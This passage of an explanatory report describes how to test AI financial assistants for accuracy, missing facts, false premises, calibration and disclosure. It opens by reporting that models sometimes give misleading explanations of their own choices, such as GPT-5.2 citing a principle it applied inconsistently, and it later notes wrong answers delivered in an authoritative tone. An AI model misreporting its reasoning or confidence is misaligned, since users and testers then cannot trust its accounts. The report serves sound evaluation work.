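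But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was about 6% to 9% for the leading companies' models. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

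Most of the misleading explanations probably had a more ordinary cause than the hidden bias that example suggests. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most often misleading if education or occupation had changed, while changing race, sex or age made no difference. The models seem to have had the most trouble describing how they used the facts that mattered most. This is a problem for financial advice, because those are the facts a disclosure has to get right.

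The findings of the two studies led by Mayne are consistent if a model can roughly identify what its answer depends on but not the value at which the answer would change. If so, a user can put some trust in "this depends mostly on your loan rate", but much less in "I'd change my mind at 17%" when the model has given that number without testing it. None of the tasks involved advising someone about her own money, so it is worth running the disclosure test on such advice directly.

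### Calculating the flip point

An assistant can often calculate its flip point instead of guessing it. If the recommendation comes from a formula running in code, the assistant can solve for the rate at which the two options cost the same, here 16.8%, and report it. That disclosure is accurate as long as the recommendation follows the code, which the tester can check by changing the rate.

No such formula determines how much someone should hold in stocks, but the assistant can still run the experiment on itself. Before replying, it can submit altered copies of the user's request in fresh conversations and see which changes affect the answer. Bakshi and colleagues spent about $98 on the 47,264 requests for their audit and its checks, or about a fifth of a cent each. Twenty altered copies would cost about four cents at that price, though longer replies would cost more.

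Suppose the assistant was about to tell the woman who hopes to retire at 62 to hold 45% in stocks "because of your age and your need for income". It reruns her case, changing one fact at a time, and finds that making her ten years younger raises her suggested stock share by 5 percentage points, while moving her risk answer one step towards caution lowers it by 25. It should then tell her, "I'd suggest about 45% in stocks, mostly because you said you'd take average risks. If the more cautious statement fits you better, I'd suggest about 20%. Which is closer?"

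## Testing accuracy, missing facts and stated confidence

An assistant can correctly name the fact its advice depends on and still get the rules wrong. It might tell the woman who hopes to retire at 62 that its answer depends mostly on her attitude to risk, then quote an outdated tax threshold. Tests that vary a client's facts won't catch this mistake, because it will appear in every version of the answer, so testers also need to ask questions with known answers.

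Developers, regulators and consumer bodies could all use the test plan below. Developers can run the tests before release, and consumer bodies can run them on the versions available to the public.

| Test | What goes in | What to score | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Complete questions with a dated answer key | Answers with every critical item right | Counting an omission and an invented rule as the same failure |
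| False premises | Questions containing a wrong fact, each with a correct twin | Corrections and false alarms | Leaving out the correct twins |
| Missing facts | Complete cases, and copies without one decisive fact | Silent guesses and needless questions | Warning the assistant that something is missing |
| Expert criteria | Realistic requests with a marking list | Weighted points, with a pass mark for critical items | Letting extra detail make up for a missing decisive assumption |
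| Confidence | Questions with known answers | Brier score | Averaging easy and hard questions together |
| Ranges | Quantities that will soon be known | Coverage and width | Counting 100 forecasts of one market as 100 results |
| Users | Advice that is wrong for half its readers | Who notices | Asking readers whether they trust it |

### Accuracy

For its report *Artificial Authority* (2026), Saturn, a British company that makes AI software for financial advisers, tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax and debt, asking each question five times. The 17 models still in use passed 43% of the time, according to Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. They passed 54% of the time on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% on the hard ones, which combined several tax rules and needed exact figures.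 The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, passed 61% overall and 33% on the hard questions. Paid models passed 51% of the time and free ones 37%.

The models got more right than these figures suggest, because Saturn failed any answer that missed even one required figure, rule, warning or deadline. If an answer needs ten such items and a model gets each one right 92% of the time, it will get all ten right only 43% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. A model that gets each item right 81% of the time will get all ten right 12% of the time.

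Omissions accounted for about 55% of the failures, invented rules for 6.1% and outdated guidance for 2.3%. Roughly one answer in thirty therefore failed because of an invented rule. Such errors can be expensive. One model wrongly claimed that borrowers who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times's coverage. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension tax rule incorrectly, which could have cost a user £17,500.

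Saturn serves more than 750 advice firms, which compete with free chatbots, so it gains if chatbots look unreliable. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, though it doesn't make Saturn's results wrong. Saturn's summary page contains only the headline results, and readers must give their name, email address and employer to download the full report.

A tester could label each required item as critical or useful, and apply Saturn's strictness only to the critical ones. For a question about withdrawing a pension, the tax due is critical, while a link to the tax office is useful. The tester can then publish the share of answers in which every critical item is correct, along with the average share of all items correct per answer.

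Results also depend heavily on the questions. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), six closed models (available only through their developers' services) scored between 65% and 100% on retirement planning and between 40% and 100% on income tax. The scores are all multiples of five points, which suggests about 20 questions per topic. With so few questions, a ten-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance.

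A score of 43% on 121 questions has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is how far luck in the choice of questions typically moves the score. Asking each question five times shows how consistent the model's answers are, but it doesn't make the score as precise as asking 605 different questions would.

Some apparent errors come from questions that leave out necessary details. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) reports that models' scores consistently rose when researchers added the missing details without changing the official answers. For example, the question "What is the tax-free allowance?" must specify a country, a tax year and a kind of income before anyone can mark the answer.

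The instructions sent with each question also affect the results. In its pilots, the FCA tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a bare prompt, with more context, and with added examples. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British government services and found that giving them examples made their answers shorter and less accurate. A tester should therefore use the product as customers get it, without adding context or examples.

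### Wrong facts in the question

Users sometimes state things that aren't true, and an assistant that accepts a false statement will build its advice on it. In September 2025 the British consumer association Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools and included a deliberately flawed one in each of four subjects. One was the ISA question mentioned earlier, in which ChatGPT and Copilot accepted a false £25,000 allowance. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and the last two also suggested what to do with the £5,000 above the real limit, according to Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*

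Meta AI came last overall but caught an error that ChatGPT missed, so a tester shouldn't rely on average scores to measure how well a tool catches such errors. The averages also weren't very stable. In 2026 Which? tested the free versions of five of the tools on money questions alone.

| Tool | 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights, 2025 | 15 questions on money, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
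| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested |

Perplexity fell from first place to joint last. Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample, which is a fair criticism of the ranking. OpenAI said that its own tests with search on gave different results. The individual errors are harder to dismiss than the ranking. Copilot and Google AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist.

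In the second test, accuracy counted for only 20 of the 100 marks for each question, and honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility made up the other 80. A clear, responsible-sounding answer with the wrong tax rate could therefore still score well, which is the opposite of Saturn's problem. Which? also sells money guidance, for £49 a year, so it too has some financial interest in the results.

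A fuller test would pair each question that contains a false assumption with a correct version. For the woman who wants to retire at 62, one version might include "My Medicare starts at 65" and the other "My Medicare starts when I retire at 62". The assistant should correct only the second. Without the correct versions, a model that disputed every assumption would get full marks.

### Missing facts

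Removing a fact tests disclosure more directly, because the tester knows exactly what the assistant has to ask for or assume. The debt consolidation case works well here too:

1. Write a complete case with a clear answer. The woman gives her card debts and payments as before, and has an offer of an unsecured five-year loan at 12% with a 5% fee.
2. Make a copy that leaves out the loan rate, which is decisive.
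3. Make another copy that leaves out something unimportant, such as the lender's name.
4. Send each version several times in separate conversations, with a simulated user ready to answer questions.
5. Sort the replies as in the table.

| Reply | Complete case | Loan rate missing |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the loan rate | Needless question | Pass |
| Recommends the loan at a stated rate | Pass | Pass, if it calls the rate an assumption and says when the advice would change |
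| Gives separate answers for low and high rates | Needlessly long | Pass |
| Recommends the loan without mentioning a rate | Pass | Fail, because it guessed silently |

The second copy should get the same marks as the complete case, since the assistant doesn't need to ask for the lender's name. To judge whether the assistant chose the best of the passing replies, the tester can apply the earlier rule for asking or assuming. Here the borrower can read the rate from her offer, so asking for it is best.

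Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, ran a similar test on deep research agents, which search the web at length and write reports. They took nearly 900 research questions and removed details such as the place, the period or the technical terms. With all of these details removed, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the set of questions. It stated an assumption in 8% to 33%, and answered as if nothing were missing in the remaining 55% to 74%. When only the scope, such as the country or period, was missing, it asked in fewer than 2% of cases.

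The vaguer questions did not significantly change how well the agents' citations supported their claims. A tester who checked only the citations would have missed the problem, because the agents gave well-sourced answers to a different question.

In the 2026 test by Which?, researchers asked chatbots about travel insurance for people with medical conditions but did not say they were in Britain. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back over 60 to 180 days of medical history, but British insurers generally want at least the past two to five years. The chatbots did better when asked how much the user could borrow for a mortgage. All five asked for the user's salary, and three also asked about the deposit.

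The newest models vary widely in how well they identify missing information and ask targeted questions about it. On the Scale Labs leaderboard for HiL-Bench, a general test of this skill in agents, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 80 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.

### How a missing-fact test can go wrong

A tester may remove a fact that doesn't affect the answer. Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about an eczema drug, and the answer still scored full marks because it covered severe cases anyway. A financial tester can avoid this by checking that the answer changes between two plausible values of the missing fact. If the loan is the better choice at 12% but not at 20%, the rate is worth removing.

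The test may also reveal to the model that facts are missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the prompt warned models that critical information might be missing, and any question they asked returned all the removed text. That suited a study of when agents should ask, but it would overstate how well a financial assistant performs, because its users give no such warning.

The simulated user therefore needs rules. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), it answers only what the assistant asked, in under 20 words, and never gives numbers. If the assistant vaguely asks for "more details", the simulated user asks which details it needs. A financial test would have to let the simulated user give numbers, since the missing fact is often an interest rate.

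Noticing a gap and asking a good question about it are separate skills. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal advice in Chinese, requires the model to ask a question so that researchers can judge the question alone. One specialised legal model was fairly good at spotting omissions but worse than most general models at asking useful questions. *QuestBench* (2025) removes exactly one value from each problem and has the model choose what to ask from a list. A financial test should instead have the model write its own question, because an assistant talking to a customer has no list to choose from.

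A single score for asking and accuracy can mislead. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that help people with tasks, uses

*U* = accuracy / (1 + questions per case)

If accuracy is divided by one plus the share of cases in which an assistant asks a question, an assistant that gets 90% of cases right and asks in half of them scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.60, the same as one that gets 60% right and never asks. Treating the two as equal may be reasonable for a robot fetching cups, but a borrower would gladly answer a question to avoid a bad loan. Testers should report separately how often an assistant guesses without saying so and how often it asks needless questions.

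### Criteria written by experts

In some benchmarks, experts write marking criteria for each request, because an answer key can't determine whether a reply is complete and suitably cautious. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. One category of criteria covers how the reply handles uncertainty.

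A short list for the debt case with the rate missing might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks for the loan rate, or gives the rate above which the loan stops being worthwhile | +10 |
| Asks whether the loan is secured on her home | +8 |
| Gives the cost of staying with the cards, about $23,400 | +6 |
| Warns that new spending on the cards would undo the benefit | +4 |
| Names a source of free debt advice | +2 |
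| Presents a guessed rate as the lender's offer | −8 |

The score is the points earned divided by the 30 positive points available. A reply that recommends the loan, meets the other four positive criteria and never mentions the rate gets 20 out of 30, or 67%. That would be an excellent score by PRBench standards, but without the rate the recommendation is a guess. The tester should fail any reply that misses the decisive assumption, whatever its score.

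PRBench takes its scoring method from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. HealthBench separately scores whether a model seeks missing context, using some conversations that contain enough information and others that don't. It also distinguishes uncertainty that more information could resolve from uncertainty that can't be resolved.

In November 2025 the best model scored 51% on PRBench's finance tasks and 39% on the harder half. Muse Spark 1.3 now leads the Scale Labs finance leaderboard with 59.5%. Meta, which makes Muse Spark, bought a 49% stake in PRBench's publisher, Scale AI, in 2025, so it would be worth having an outside body repeat the test. The benchmark is also an imperfect guide to how well models advise the public, since 74% of its finance tasks involve expert users.

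Akyürek and colleagues used an AI model, o4-mini, to grade the replies. They measured its agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.60 between the model and the experts, and 0.59 between two experts. The model was therefore about as reliable as a second expert, but experts themselves often disagreed.

Narrower criteria may be easier to mark. Wen and colleagues had an AI model sort replies by whether the agent had asked a question, stated an assumption or done neither, and the model's agreement with human markers was 0.92. That favours criteria such as "Gives the rate above which the loan stops being worthwhile" over "Handles uncertainty well", which a grader could award to a reply that says only "results may vary".

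Positive criteria can also favour longer replies, which have more chances to meet them. Some of the models that Akyürek and colleagues tested wrote nearly twice as much as the best performers. Testers should publish the average reply length beside the score. A list of criteria designed for complete answers can penalise an assistant for asking a question, because a reply that only asks for the loan rate contains no totals. The simulated user should answer the question before the grader marks the whole conversation.

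### Stated confidence

To test calibration, the tester asks a question with a known answer, then asks the assistant how likely its answer is to be right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

*N* is the number of answers, *pᵢ* is the stated probability that answer *i* is right, and *oᵢ* is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and stating 50% every time scores 0.25. Each assistant in this table is right 60% of the time.

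| Stated confidence | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² | 0.33 |
| 60% every time | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² | 0.24 |
| 90% on half the questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 30% on the rest, where it is right 30% of the time | 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 | 0.15 |

The second assistant is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to check. The third is far more useful, which is why it has a lower (better) score.

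Testers should report calibration separately for the easiest questions and the hard ones, because an average can hide large errors. If the models in Saturn's study had claimed 43% confidence in every answer, their confidence would have matched their overall accuracy. But they would have been 11 points underconfident on the easiest questions and 31 points overconfident on the hard ones, where users most need a warning.

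Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models' confidence is still a poor guide to their accuracy. The overly narrow ranges that Epstein and colleagues found are one example. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions released in 2025, models also had to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. GPT-4o was right about 3% of the time, with a typical gap of nearly 90 points between its confidence and its accuracy. This result exaggerates overconfidence, however, because the organisers had kept only questions that leading models got wrong.

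More recent models differ in how often they decline questions they can't answer correctly. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, takes the responses that aren't fully correct and measures what share of them are wrong answers, rather than partly correct answers or refusals. In 2026 that share was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. For money questions, Randall reports that the models in Saturn's study gave wrong answers in the same authoritative tone as correct ones.

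Replies normally express confidence through tone rather than a percentage, so the tester should also ask ordinary readers to estimate how likely each reply is to be right, as Steyvers and colleagues did. Applying the same Brier formula to those estimates measures how well the wording conveys the assistant's reliability.

### Ranges

For a range, the basic measure is coverage, meaning the share of ranges that contain the true value. Suppose an assistant gives 100 ranges that should each have an 80% chance of being right, and 58 of them are. If the 80% were accurate and the results independent, the standard error would be

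√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. The result is 22 points too low, more than five standard errors, so the assistant is overconfident. A result of 77 would have been well within the range of chance.

Coverage alone is easy to game, because an assistant could hit exactly 80% by giving 80 absurdly wide ranges and 20 absurdly narrow ones. The interval score prevents this by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the range, so lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range. If an assistant predicts a mortgage rate between 6.5% and 7.5% and the rate turns out to be 7.7%, it scores 1.0 + 10 × 0.2 = 3.0. A range from 6% to 8% would have scored 2.0.

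The forecasts must also be independent. If all 100 ranges are for house prices in different cities over the same year, a national slump could make most of them miss at once, and the standard error would be much larger than 4 points. A tester can reduce this problem by mixing subjects and dates, for example by including forecasts of next month's spending, a renewal quote for home insurance and inflation over the coming year.

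### Forecasts that take 30 years

Testers can check retirement forecasts from past start dates instead of waiting decades for the outcome. They give the assistant the share prices, bond yields and inflation known in, say, January 1968, ask for a safe withdrawal and a range, and compare the answers with what happened. Repeating this for later start dates shows how well the method works in good and bad economic conditions.

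This has two serious limits. First, American data since 1927 include more than 800 monthly start dates followed by a full 30 years of data, but only three 30-year periods that don't overlap. Retirements that began in 1968 and 1969 share 29 of their 30 years, so they are nearly the same test. Second, the model's training data cover the inflation of the 1970s, which may lead it to lower its 1968 forecast. Testing the assistant's code avoids some of this hindsight if someone sets the code's assumptions using only data from before the start date, although the designer still knows what happened later.

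The other substitute is to apply the assistant's advice to thousands of simulated lives, as Choukhmane and colleagues did when they compared GPT-5.2 with their economic model. They tested both on the same simulated pay, job losses and market returns, so neither could do better through luck.

A simulation can provide many independent cases, but it tests advice only against the economy its designer built. Choukhmane and colleagues, for example, assumed that a broad share index was the most efficient mix of stocks, so the ideal saver in their model never held a less diversified mix. The assumed economy also affects whether a stated probability looks accurate. The earlier 85% estimate for withdrawals of $24,000 a year would look well calibrated if simulated returns averaged 4% after inflation, but not if they averaged 3% or 5%. The tester should run all three simulations and give credit to an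 assistant that explains how the chance depends on the return.

### Tests on users

A disclosure can pass every test so far and still fail because nobody takes it in. Experiments on reliance measure whether people follow advice, but a tester can also check what readers understood:

1. Give each participant a character to play, as in the home-buying test suggested earlier, with a page of financial facts and the assistant's advice. For half of them, the facts contradict the decisive assumption.
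2. Ask what the character should do.
3. Hide the reply and ask, "Which one fact would be most likely to change this advice?" Participants should answer in their own words, because a list of options would remind them.
4. Ask whether that fact holds for their character.

The main score is the share of people who reject the advice when the assumption is false, minus the share who reject it when the assumption is true. If 70% reject it in the first case and 10% in the second, the score is 60 points. The tester needs about 170 people whose papers contradict the assumption for each version of the reply to detect an improvement from 50% to 65% in the share who notice a false assumption.

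Asking participants whether they trust the assistant is a poor substitute for measuring how carefully they check its replies. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people checked replies less carefully after the assistant asked clarifying questions, but their trust ratings didn't show this. They did report less need to double-check when asked specifically about that. They also rated the clarifying questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness.

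### Retesting after updates

Developers update their models often, sometimes several times a year, so a test result should include the model's version and date. Testers should repeat the tests after a new model, a change to the assistant's instructions or a new data connection. They should also update the answer key each tax year, because an old key will mark up-to-date answers as wrong.

Incomplete requests need particular attention in testing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports Yang and colleagues' finding that results on prompts with missing details were twice as likely to get worse after a change of model or prompt. It also cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason made them more accurate but reduced how often they declined unanswerable questions by an average of 24%. An update could therefore raise an assistant's accuracy score while making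 it more likely to guess without saying so.

The tester should compare the old and new versions question by question. Suppose an update fixes 5 of 121 answers and breaks 15. The pass rate falls by only 8 percentage points, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the update had made no real difference. The developer can also examine the 15 broken answers to find the problem.

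For advice without a right answer, such as how much to hold in stocks, the tester should again compare any change after an update with the variation between repeats of the same prompt. That variation averaged up to about 4 points in trials by Bakshi and colleagues, so a 3-point change in one client's recommendation may be ordinary variation. If the average across hundreds of clients rises by 3 points, the model's assumptions have probably changed, and the developer should find out which ones before customers act on the new advice.

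Some test questions should stay private because a developer can train a model on published ones, deliberately or by accident. Akyürek and colleagues published all 1,100 of their tasks but kept a separate private set. If a new model improves much more on the public questions than on the private ones, its training data probably included the public answers.
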